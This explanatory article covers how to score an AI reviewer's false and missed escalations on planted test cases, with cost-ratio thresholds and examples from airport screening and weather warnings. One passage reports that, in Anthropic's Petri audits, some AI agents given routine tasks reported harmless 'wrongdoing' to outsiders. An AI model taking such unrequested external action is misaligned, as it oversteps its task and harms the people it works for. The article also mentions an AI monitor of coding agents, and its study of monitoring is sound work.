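# Scoring false escalations and missed escalations on test cases with known answers

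## Escalation, planted cases and the two errors

Escalation means passing a case to a human or a higher authority instead of carrying on. A bank clerk who sends an odd transfer to the fraud desk escalates it, and so does a nurse who calls a doctor to a patient's bed. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly face the same choice, because companies use them to do and check more work than any staff could read in full. OpenAI, for example, uses an AI monitor to review the sessions of its internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, people at the company see only the interactions that appear problematic.

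A system in that position can escalate a benign case, which is a false escalation, or fail to escalate a dangerous one, which is a missed escalation. To train or test the system, developers have to decide how heavily each error counts, and they need a way to tell when the system has made one.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that routes a decision to a human, a more authorised agent or an external workflow, with the agent's work on hold until an answer arrives. Every escalation therefore causes at least a delay and takes a few minutes of somebody's attention. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out that an agent that calls a tool or commits a change to a codebase has also chosen not to ask, even if nobody notices the choice. In their model, an agent that escalates too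 little spreads its mistakes at scale, while one that always escalates saves its human colleagues no work.

False escalations can also cause missed dangers, as hospitals have found. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* names false positives as a major contributor to alert fatigue, in which staff stop heeding warnings. Many hospitals respond by letting staff mute an alert for a while. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled the effect of muting on one sepsis-warning system in a regional health system. With muting, the system's score fell to 0.53 on a standard measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off early false alarms, and muting those also silenced the later alarms that mattered.

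### Why real use gives a poor answer key

If an AI reviewer passes a work log as harmless, nobody opens it, so nobody learns whether it was harmless. The organisation can count the escalated logs that turned out to be benign, but not the dangerous logs that the reviewer passed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the true answer is known only for the cases that someone chose to check.

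The gap matters more because the checked cases usually don't resemble the rest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the condition only with an invasive examination, so only patients sent for one have a firm diagnosis. Three models trained on those patients ranked them fairly well, scoring 0.740 to 0.770 on the same kind of scale. Among untested patients the scores were 0.381 to 0.478. These scores measure something slightly different, because the researchers had no diagnosis for untested patients and used major cardiac events in the next 30 days as a stand-in. Still, a score below 0.5 is worse than chance and means that the models tended to give the higher risk to the safer patient.

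Doctors see symptoms and blood tests that the model does not. When they send a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram for the invasive examination, something else has usually worried them, so the normal-looking electrocardiograms in the training data come disproportionately from sick people. The same thing can happen in other kinds of review. If a company opened ordinary-looking work logs only after a tip-off, its records would have the same bias, and a reviewer trained on them could learn to treat ordinary-looking logs as suspicious.

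A successful escalation can look like a false one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians see the warning, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds, so the prediction looks wrong in the data. The model appears less accurate as treatment improves, a pattern the medical literature calls being a victim of one's own success. An AI reviewer has the same problem when it stops a harmful action and the harm would have been the proof that it was right. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use the model or do without it. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they estimate an average effect, so they don't show whether any single warning was right, which a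 developer needs to know to score a single decision.

### How planted cases supply the answer

A planted case is a test case that someone inserts into a system's work, knowing its true answer. The answer exists before the system acts and doesn't depend on whether the system escalates, so neither of the difficulties above applies to that case.

Airports have used the method for a quarter of a century. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce threat image projection, software that displays fictional guns and other weapons at random on the X-ray screens of baggage checkpoints and records how the staff respond. Screeners need the fictional threats because real ones are so rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*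 (2022) that without the fictional threats, screeners get almost no feedback on whether they would spot a bomb. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate (the share of planted threats detected) falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

A hit rate on its own is easy to inflate. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) note in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* that a screener who flags every bag detects 100% of the threats but also raises a false alarm on 100% of the harmless bags. If every planted case is dangerous, the test can't measure false alarms, and always escalating earns a perfect score. Never escalating would earn one if every case were benign, so a useful test needs both kinds.

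Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared two versions of the software that plants test images in airport X-ray screening. In cabin baggage, the software projects a weapon into the image of a passenger's real bag, at a rate of about one bag in 50 in their study, so every planted case is a threat. Some of the 333 cabin screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted weapon, and one did so at a rate of 19%, but nobody could tell how many of those alarms were false, because a real bag may hold a real knife. In hold baggage, where screeners usually do not see the passengers, the software can show the image of an entire fictional bag. The designers combined each of 64 explosive devices with eight bags and also showed every bag without its device. Half of the planted images were therefore harmless, and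 the system could measure both misses and false alarms. Because the same bag appears with and without the bomb, screeners also cannot do well merely by recognising which bags belong to the test. Someone planting work logs could copy this design by writing each log twice, once with the dangerous step and once without it.

Twenty years later, the cabin version still had the same problem. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They could not calculate a false alarm rate because the system kept only total counts of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for ordinary breaches such as oversized bottles of liquid. They did find that screeners who detected more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which auditors try to carry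 real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of detection in those tests. However, planted threats were easier to find than the auditors' real ones, so hit rates on planted cases are more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

AI developers have begun to plant cases of their own. Anthropic used the auditing tool described in *Petri* (2025) to place AI models as agents in fictional organisations. It gave them routine tasks, such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report it, in some cases to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the text made clear that the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the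 models were responding partly to the pattern of the story. If the files had contained only genuine crimes, reports prompted by that pattern would have been scored as correct.

### The four outcomes in a running example

Suppose an AI reviewer reads the logs of other AI agents' work and either escalates each log to a human or passes it. Its developers plant 1,000 logs, 200 dangerous and 800 benign. The reviewer escalates 90% of the dangerous logs and 10% of the benign ones. Each log is either dangerous or benign and is either escalated or passed, so there are four possible outcomes.

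| | Dangerous log | Benign log | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer escalates | Hit: 180 | False escalation: 80 | 260 |
| Reviewer passes | Missed escalation: 20 | Correct pass: 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases in a given set or stream that are dangerous. Among the planted logs it is 20%. In real use, suppose that it is 0.1%, or 1 log in 1,000. Developers have a practical reason for planting danger so thickly. At the real rate they would need about 200,000 logs to collect 200 dangerous ones, and a smaller number would say little about misses. With 200 dangerous logs, a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way; with 20, the margin would be about 13 points. (The price is that a reviewer trained on the planted mix may learn to expect danger far too often.)

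The counts in the table reflect two separate properties of the reviewer: how well it tells dangerous logs from benign ones, and how readily it escalates when in doubt. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology from which X-ray researchers take their measures, separates the two. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence of danger, that dangerous cases produce more on average, and that the observer flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. If the evidence follows a bell curve of equal width for both kinds of case, skill is the distance between the two curves,

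d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. Moving the cut-off changes both rates and leaves d′ alone. Sterchi and colleagues found that the equal-width assumption fails for airport screeners, so the formula is only a convenient idealisation, but it shows what a change of cut-off can do. Take a second reviewer of exactly the same skill that flags only 2% of benign logs. By the formula it catches about 69% of the dangerous ones. That comes to 139 hits, 61 missed escalations, 16 false escalations and 784 correct passes.

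How bad each of the two errors is determines the probability of danger at which a reviewer should escalate. That threshold is only as useful as the reviewer's probabilities are calibrated. A reviewer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the logs it gives a 10% chance of danger is dangerous. A reviewer can be close to right on average and still be poorly calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the escalation rates of eight language models to infer each model's confidence in its own predictions. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, but on particular groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Planted cases make such errors visible because their true answers are known.

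Planted cases can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, the training procedure assigns a number called a reward to what the model has just done, and the model gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. In the example, the reviewer reads a planted log and escalates or passes it, the developers' program looks up the true answer, and the reward depends on which cell of the table the decision falls into. Psychologists have long shifted human observers' cut-offs in much the same way, by changing how much they pay for a hit and charge for a false alarm.

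The designer therefore has to choose a score for each of the four outcomes. If every correct decision earns one point and every error earns nothing, the first reviewer scores 900 and the second 923, so training would favour the second, which lets three times as many dangerous logs through. A reviewer that never escalated anything would still score 800. Suppose instead that a false escalation carries a penalty of 1, for the time of the person who reads the log, and a missed escalation carries a penalty of 19. The first reviewer's penalties then total 20 × 19 + 80 = 460, and the second's total 61 × 19 + 16 = 1,175.

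## How two costs set one threshold

The penalties of 1 and 19 also settle what the reviewer should do with a single log before anyone knows the true answer. Suppose that the reviewer has read a log and puts the probability of danger at p. Let F be the cost of a false escalation and M the cost of a missed one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the reviewer escalates, it errs only when the log is benign, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it passes the log, it errs only when the log is dangerous, and the expected cost is pM. Escalating is cheaper when

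(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

escalate when p > F/(F + M).

The fraction on the right is the escalation threshold. With F = 1 and M = 19, it is 1/20, or 5%. A log with a 4% chance of danger has an expected cost of 0.96 if the reviewer escalates it and 0.76 if the reviewer passes it, so the reviewer should pass it. At 6%, the expected cost is 0.94 for escalating and 1.14 for passing, so the reviewer should escalate.

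A reviewer that follows the rule will therefore escalate some logs that are very probably harmless. Elkan (2001) makes the same point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, where a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both would leave it unchanged. If R is the cost ratio M/F, the threshold is 1/(1 + R). The table applies four ratios to a log with a 10% chance of danger, with the cost of a false escalation fixed at 1.

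| Cost ratio | Escalation threshold | Expected cost of escalating the 10% log | Expected cost of passing it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Pass |
| 4 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 | Pass |
| 19 | 5% | 0.9 | 1.9 | Escalate |
| 99 | 1% | 0.9 | 9.9 | Escalate |

Developers who score by plain accuracy have chosen the first row, perhaps without meaning to. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, although missing a disease is usually far worse than giving an unnecessary treatment.

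### Bonuses and penalties in all four cells

Developers often reward correct decisions as well as penalize wrong ones. Elkan handles the general case with a cost matrix, a table of costs for the four outcomes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) writes out the comparison for this matrix. The rule keeps its form, but F becomes the cost of a false escalation minus the cost of a correct pass, and M becomes the cost of a missed escalation minus the cost of a hit.

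The subtraction makes sense because the reviewer can only choose whether to escalate or pass a log, not whether the log is dangerous, so points it would receive either way don't affect the choice. If the developers add 10 points for every dangerous log, whether the reviewer escalates it or not, every reviewer's total on the planted set rises by 2,000 and no decision changes. Elkan states a narrower version, in which the designer adds the same constant to all four cells. Ling and Sheng show that the constant can differ between dangerous and benign cases. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, reduce each case to a single number, the reward for one action minus the reward for the other. Its sign gives the right action, and its size is the reward lost by choosing the wrong one.

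A bonus that depends on the decision does move the threshold. Suppose that the developers start with penalties of 1 and 19 and later add 10 points for each correct escalation, to encourage vigilance. A reviewer that misses an escalation now loses 19 points and also forgoes the 10-point bonus. The effective cost ratio is 29, and the threshold falls from 5% to 3.3%. For the log with a 4% chance of danger, passing it still has an expected score of −0.76, but escalating it now has an expected score of −0.96 + 0.40 = −0.56, so the reviewer does better to escalate. Developers who forget to count the bonus would see the reviewer escalate below 5% and blame poor judgement, even though it is following the scores they set. To keep both the bonus and the original ratio, they have to cut the penalty for a missed escalation to 9.

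| Scoring scheme | Hit | Missed escalation | False escalation | Correct pass | Effective cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 0 | −19 | −1 | 0 | 19 | 5% |
| Add 10 for every dangerous log | +10 | −9 | −1 | 0 | 19 | 5% |
| Add 10 for every hit | +10 | −19 | −1 | 0 | 29 | 3.3% |
| Add 1 for every correct decision | +1 | −19 | −1 | +1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Add 0.5 for every escalation | +0.5 | −19 | −0.5 | 0 | 39 | 2.5% |

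The fourth scheme is easy to adopt by accident because giving a point for every correct answer looks neutral. It raises the score gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2 on benign logs but barely changes the gap on dangerous ones, so the effective cost ratio drops by almost half. In the last scheme, if the bonus for escalating reaches 1, a false escalation scores at least as well as a correct pass, and the reviewer's best policy is to escalate everything. Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions rule this out by requiring that a wrong decision always cost more than a right one.

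Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. By the rule above, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 transaction when it exceeds about 4%. An AI reviewer could likewise use a lower threshold for logs from agents that can delete customer data than for logs from agents that only format documents.

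Adding a constant to both costs in a class doesn't change decisions, but it can distort totals. Elkan criticises the cost matrix published with a well-known set of German loan applications, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. A refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged whatever the applicant would have done, so both refusals should have the same cost. A consistent matrix would assign 0 to every refusal and a profit of 1 to each good loan. In both matrices, the wrong decision costs 5 more than the right one for an applicant who would default and 1 more for an applicant who would repay, so the bank should refuse when the chance of default exceeds one in six. But the matrices give different totals. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer in each of the four cells with a bank that has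 four customers who all repay. The second bank is better off by 8, but the published matrix shows a gap of 6. Developers can therefore use such a matrix to compare two reviewers on the same planted logs, but not to compare totals from sets with different shares of dangerous logs.

### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters reach the same threshold by counting costs differently. They use a cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work from 1952 and 1977. In this model, someone has to decide whether to protect against bad weather. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes. Without protection, the bad weather causes a loss L. For example, a road authority that grits a road pays for the grit even if no ice forms.

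For work logs, C is the cost of having a human read an escalated log, dangerous or not, and L is the harm that follows if nobody catches a dangerous one. Escalating always costs C, and passing a log that has probability p of being dangerous has an expected loss of pL, so the reviewer should escalate when p > C/L.

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, convert these expenses into regrets. A regret is how much more a decision costs than the one a perfect forecaster would have made. A false escalation has a regret of C, because a perfect reviewer would have spent nothing on that log. A missed escalation has a regret of L − C, because even a perfect reviewer would have paid C to have the log read. Substituting these regrets for F and M gives a threshold of C/(C + (L − C)), which is again C/L. With C = 1 and L = 20,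 the regrets are 1 and 19 and the threshold is 5%, as in the running example.

Using the whole loss L in place of M is an easy mistake, and it sets the threshold too low. The error hardly matters when L = 20, because the threshold comes out at 4.8% instead of 5%. When L = 2, it comes out at 33% instead of 50%.

The model assumes that C is smaller than L, since otherwise protection would never be worthwhile, and that protection always prevents the loss. But people who read escalated logs sometimes fail to stop the harm. If they stop it only half the time, escalating a dangerous log saves 10 on average rather than 20, and the threshold doubles to 10%.

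### Comparing a reviewer with no reviewer at all

A total penalty of 460 means little without a comparison. The simplest policies to compare it with treat every log alike, so they need no reviewer. Escalating all 1,000 planted logs produces 800 false escalations, for a total penalty of 800. Passing them all produces 200 missed escalations, for a total penalty of 3,800.

| Policy on the planted set | False escalations | Missed escalations | Penalty (F = 1, M = 19) | Full expense (C = 1, L = 20) |
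|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 800 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| First reviewer (90% of dangerous logs, 10% of benign) | 80 | 20 | 460 | 660 |
| Second reviewer (69% and 2%) | 16 | 61 | 1,175 | 1,375 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The last two columns differ by 200 in every row, which is the price of reading the 200 dangerous logs.

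Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing a system's cost by the cost of the better constant policy, meaning one that makes the same decision every time. If the score is above 1, the organisation would do better to discard the system and follow that policy. The first reviewer scores 460/800, or 0.575, and the second scores 1.47. The second reviewer judges 92% of the planted logs correctly but would still be worth discarding, at least until someone changed its cut-off.

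The proper baseline is the better of the two constant policies, escalating everything or escalating nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate and the two costs can follow it without reading a log. The second reviewer seems to cut costs by 69% compared with escalating nothing, but it raises them by 47% compared with escalating everything. Which policy is better depends on the base rate, and at 1 dangerous log in 1,000, escalating nothing would be better.

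Weather forecasters use a scale with the same zero point. *Decisions decisions*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), assigns 0 to the better constant policy and 1 to a perfect oracle. On that scale the first reviewer scores 0.425 and the second −0.47. These values are the same for penalties and full expenses, because the scale measures each cost as the excess over a perfect reviewer's. Dividing the full expenses, 660 by 1,000, would give 0.66 instead of Ferrer's 0.575.

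However, published values of this kind often describe the best that a forecast could do. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the lower-cost option of always acting or never acting as its reference, but it reports the value at the best probability threshold for each ratio of cost to loss. GenCast's measure is also calculated using the best option, and because the options include always acting and never acting, it can never fall below zero. These figures measure how much useful information a forecast contains, so they would not show that a reviewer was using the wrong cut-off.

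The two reviewers show how large that gap can be. Both have a d′ of about 2.56. Under the equal-width bell curves used to calculate that figure, the best cut-off for costs of 1 and 19 would escalate about 97% of the dangerous planted logs and 25% of the benign ones. Either reviewer could use that cut-off, which would give a penalty of about 312 and a value of 0.61. The first reviewer's own cut-off corresponds to escalating when the probability of danger exceeds 20%, which would suit a cost ratio of 4. The second reviewer's corresponds to about 64%, which would suit a missed escalation costing about half as much as a false one. Both are negligent by the intended ratio of 19, even though the first looks well balanced, with an error rate of 10% on each kind of log.

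Scores that leave costs out still reward some threshold, and it may be one that nobody would choose. Taggart and colleagues, who work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, discuss the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Forecasters maximise it by warning whenever the probability exceeds

hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

counted over their record so far. For the first reviewer that is 180/460, or 39%, and the figure would shift as its record changed. The bureau's own targets for fire weather warnings have a similar flaw. Each region must detect at least 70% of events, and no more than 40% of its warnings may be false. If a region nears the end of the year with detections comfortably above target but too many false alarms, its best strategy is to warn only when dangerous fire weather is almost certain. With fixed costs for the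 two errors, a region would have no reason to change its threshold late in the year.

### Danger and self-doubt as separate grounds for escalating

An AI system may escalate because a case could be dangerous or because it doubts its own answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a threshold for self-doubt. Their agent first makes a prediction, for example whether a lender will approve a loan application, and then either acts on it or hands the decision to a human. Handing it over costs some human labour, and acting on a wrong prediction costs more. If q is the agent's probability of being correct, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × error cost. The agent should therefore escalate when

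q < 1 − (escalation cost / error cost).

This is the cost-loss model with a wrong answer in the place of bad weather. With costs of 1 and 20, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 95% sure of its answer. (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define their cost ratio as error cost over escalation cost, which corresponds to L/C rather than M/F. Their ratio of 4 means escalating above a 25% chance of error, whereas a ratio of 4 in the first table above gives a threshold of 20%.)

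The two rules agree when the reviewer leans toward calling a log benign. If it is 94% sure that the log is benign, it sees a 6% chance of danger and a 6% chance of being wrong, so it escalates under both rules. The rules differ when the reviewer is 99% sure that a log is dangerous. The danger rule calls for escalation, but under the self-doubt rule the reviewer is confident enough to act on its own answer. That would be sensible if it had the authority to block the dangerous action, but the reviewer in the running example can only escalate or pass. An instruction to escalate "when unsure" would therefore give it no reason to report the most obvious dangers.

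An agent can also be very unsure when nothing dangerous is at stake. Suppose it doesn't know which of two names a user would prefer for a file, asking costs 1 and the wrong name costs 1.25. By the self-doubt rule, it should ask only if it is less than 20% sure. With two names, it can always be at least 50% sure of one, so it should pick a name without asking. Developers who plant only difficult logs would test how the reviewer handles doubt, but not whether it escalates danger it has clearly recognised. To test that, they also need to plant logs in which the danger is plain.

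DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises its expected cost, and that a larger bias in either direction raises it further. An agent that overrates its accuracy by 10 points and applies the 95% threshold will keep acting until its true accuracy falls below 85%. At 85%, acting has an expected cost of 3, while asking a human costs 1. Even a small bias matters when the threshold for danger is low. A reviewer that understates every danger by 5 points will pass a log with a true 9% chance of danger. Passing that log has an expected cost of 1.71, while escalating it has an expected cost of 0.91.

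## How to choose the cost ratio

The running example has so far assumed a ratio of 19, but a real organisation needs a basis for its ratio. It can estimate the harm from each type of error, infer a ratio from decisions its staff have already made, or work back from a limit on staff time or on one of the error rates.

### Estimating the two harms

The direct method is to estimate the cost of each error in dollars. Suppose a person takes 15 minutes to read an escalated log, which costs $15, and an unread dangerous log leads to $300 of damage on average. In the cost-loss model, C is 15 and L is 300, so a false escalation costs $15 and a missed one costs $285, a ratio of 19.

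The average damage is hard to estimate because rare disasters can dominate it. If one dangerous log in 1,000 leads to a loss of $1 million that the first estimate left out, the average rises by $1,000. The ratio then rises from 19 to about 86, and the threshold drops from 5% to 1.2%. A company that has never suffered such a loss can't use its own records to estimate how often one happens, so most of that ratio would come from a guess.

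People who can't put a price on a harm can often say how many harmless logs a colleague should read to catch one more dangerous one. That number is the cost ratio. Asking for it in two ways exposes inconsistencies. If a manager says 19 but also says that staff shouldn't bother with logs that have less than a 10% chance of danger, the second answer implies a ratio of 9.

The right ratio also depends on whose harms count. Taggart and colleagues advise that when a forecast serves a single business, that business's own costs and losses should determine the ratio. A public warning reaches people with very different amounts to lose, and no single ratio is best for all of them, so the weather service has to consult the communities it warns. Weather agencies have long chosen how strong a wind counts as a gale, but they have less often chosen a cost ratio explicitly.

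### Inferring a ratio from past decisions

A service that has never stated a cost ratio still behaves as if it had one. To find it, Taggart and colleagues recommend a method from signal detection theory that uses the borderline case, which the service only just flags. They show that dividing the number of false alarms by the number of misses can give a badly wrong ratio, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

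The method uses the two bell curves introduced earlier. The hit rate and the false alarm rate show where the cut-off lies on each curve. The height of the dangerous curve at that point, divided by the height of the benign curve, says how much more often borderline evidence comes from a dangerous case than from a benign one. Multiplying by the numbers of cases gives the odds that a borderline case is dangerous:

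odds = [φ(z(hit rate)) / φ(z(false alarm rate))] × (dangerous cases / benign cases),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A consistent service is indifferent between flagging and passing the borderline case, so its cost ratio is 1 divided by these odds. For the first reviewer in the running example, with rates of 90% and 10%, the two heights are equal. The odds are 200/800, or 1 to 4, which gives the ratio of 4 mentioned earlier.

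Taggart and colleagues tried the method on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They had turned two sets of forecasts into heavy-rain warnings by the same rule, warning whenever the chance of more than 50 mm exceeded 25%. That rule corresponds to a ratio of 3, so they already knew what answer the method should give.

| Forecasts | False alarms | Misses | Shortcut (false alarms / misses) | Signal-detection estimate |
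|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 205 | 296 | 0.7 | About 3 |
| Official, edited by meteorologists | 531 | 178 | 3.0 | About 8 |

The automated system seems to give a miss less weight than a false alarm when the ratio is estimated with the shortcut. The signal-detection estimate is right for that system but much too high for the official forecasts. Part of the error comes from the method, which tends to overstate the ratio when the event is this rare. Taggart and colleagues suggest a rough correction that would lower the two figures to about 2 and to between 4 and 5. The rest of the error arises because the official forecasts overstated the chance of heavy rain, so the same rule produced more warnings, just as a greater fear of misses would have done.

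A cost ratio inferred from people's decisions reflects both what they value and how well they judge probabilities. Inferring it also requires a count of missed escalations, which a review service doesn't have for its real cases. A company could get that count by giving its planted logs to experienced human reviewers, then calculate the ratio from their decisions. That ratio would describe the reviewers' habits, and the company would still have to decide whether those habits were right.

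### Working back from a limit

Sometimes the only firm number is how many cases people have time to read. Suppose the AI reviewer handles 10,000 logs a day in real use, 10 of them dangerous, and staff can read only 100. The best they can do is read the 100 logs with the highest probability of danger, however harmful each type of error is. The lowest probability among those 100 is then the escalation threshold, which implies a cost ratio.

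The table applies this to a reviewer with the skill assumed throughout, a d′ of about 2.56, and equal-width bell curves.

| Logs that staff can read each day | Dangerous logs found, out of 10 | Chance that the last log read is dangerous | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 6.5% | 14 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 2.9% | 33 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 0.75% | 133 |

Developers who expect staff to read 100 logs a day could set the penalties at 1 for a false escalation and 65 for a missed one, and a well-calibrated reviewer would then escalate about 100. They can also use the table to check staffing. Going from 100 reads a day to 200 finds roughly one more dangerous log and adds 99 harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed escalation is more than about 94 times as bad as a false one. A company that considers a miss 19 times as bad needs only about 27 reads a day. If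 it pays for 200, it either has too many readers or considers misses worse than that ratio implies.

A fixed cap on reading lowers the implied cost ratio when dangerous logs become more common. If an attack raised the number of dangerous logs from 10 to 100 a day and staff still read only 100 logs, the last one read would have about a 21% chance of being dangerous. The implied ratio would fall below 4, and half of the dangerous logs would go unread when extra reading would do the most good. It is safer to use the cap to find a ratio for ordinary days, then keep that ratio and call in more people when escalations surge.

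The remaining method, called the Neyman–Pearson approach, caps an error rate instead of a workload. The designer sets the highest acceptable rate for one type of error, then makes the other as rare as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best rule under such a cap flags a case when its evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a dangerous case than from a benign one, and the cap determines how much more likely.

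The approach suits people who refuse to put a number on how bad a disaster would be but will say that a reviewer must catch 90% of dangerous logs. Developers can test whether a reviewer meets that requirement on planted cases. If the planted logs resemble real ones, the reviewer will catch the same share of dangerous logs in real use, however rare they are.

The cap still implies a cost ratio, which can be surprisingly high. A reviewer of the assumed skill meets the 90% requirement by escalating 10% of benign logs. On the planted set, this implies a ratio of 4. In real use, it implies a ratio of 999, with 999 false escalations a day to catch 9 out of 10 dangerous logs. Anyone who sets a cap should calculate the implied ratio and ask whether they would defend it.

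Some targets resemble Neyman–Pearson caps but behave differently. The Australian fire weather target described earlier limits the share of warnings that turn out false, which depends on how common dangerous weather is. Taggart and colleagues point out that forecasts must be more skilful to meet the target in regions where dangerous weather is less common. They also note that a very accurate service has little reason to improve, because it will almost certainly meet the target under many different warning rules.

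### Why a false escalation has no fixed cost

The calculations so far assign the same cost to the first false escalation of the day and the hundredth. But readers who keep opening harmless logs may start to skim and miss dangerous logs that the AI reviewer correctly sent them. The cost of a false escalation is therefore the reader's time plus any harm from dangerous logs they later miss as a result.

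Suppose a reader receives seven dangerous logs a day, and overlooking one causes a loss of 20. If alert fatigue from each extra false escalation makes the reader 0.1 percentage points more likely to overlook each of the seven, it raises F by 7 × 20 × 0.001, or 0.14, from 1 to 1.14. This is a small correction, lowering a ratio of 19 to about 17. If the effect were ten times as large, F would be 2.4 and the ratio about 8, which would be a reason to rethink the threshold.

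Taggart and colleagues cite several studies in which too many warnings wore people out and made them less willing to respond. They also cite a 2015 study by LeClerc and Joslyn, which suggests that false alarms moderately reduce trust in forecasts, while stating the probability clearly has a stronger positive effect. Taggart and colleagues conclude from this that a public warning service can choose from a range of cost ratios without losing its audience, if it communicates well. An AI reviewer could likewise send each log with its estimated chance of danger, so that a reader who finds nothing in a log with a 6% chance doesn't think it was sent by mistake.

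Staying attentive during a long shift is a different problem from trusting a weather forecast. The sepsis study described earlier is closer to the attention problem, and there muting repeated alerts did serious damage. A company can't assume that its readers will tolerate false escalations as well as the public tolerates false weather warnings. It can test this by planting dangerous logs in the readers' queue at different rates of false escalation and counting how many they catch.

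A better detector reduces the review load without changing the cost ratio. *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express) describes a new tool for finding images of child sexual abuse. In early testing with partners, the tool flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, so each flagged image was about twice as likely to be a true case.

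When the flagged case concerns a person, F also includes the harm to that person if the suspicion is wrong. A false escalation to the police can harm an innocent user far more than it burdens the officer who reads it.

### OpenAI's police referrals

In June 2025 a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the posts, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI suspended the account but did not call the police. A spokeswoman later said the activity did not meet the company's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others."

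Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she kept discussing firearms with ChatGPT after the suspension, until February 2026, and that OpenAI says it found her second account only after she had been named as the attacker. On 10 February she shot her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

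OpenAI's staff had disagreed about the general policy as well as this case. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting where employees reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigations team wanted to refer far more than the 15 to 30 cases the company typically sent to the police each year. The legal team, reportedly echoing the chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for more privacy. The company argued that over-enforcement also does harm, for instance to a young person and their family when officers turn up unannounced.

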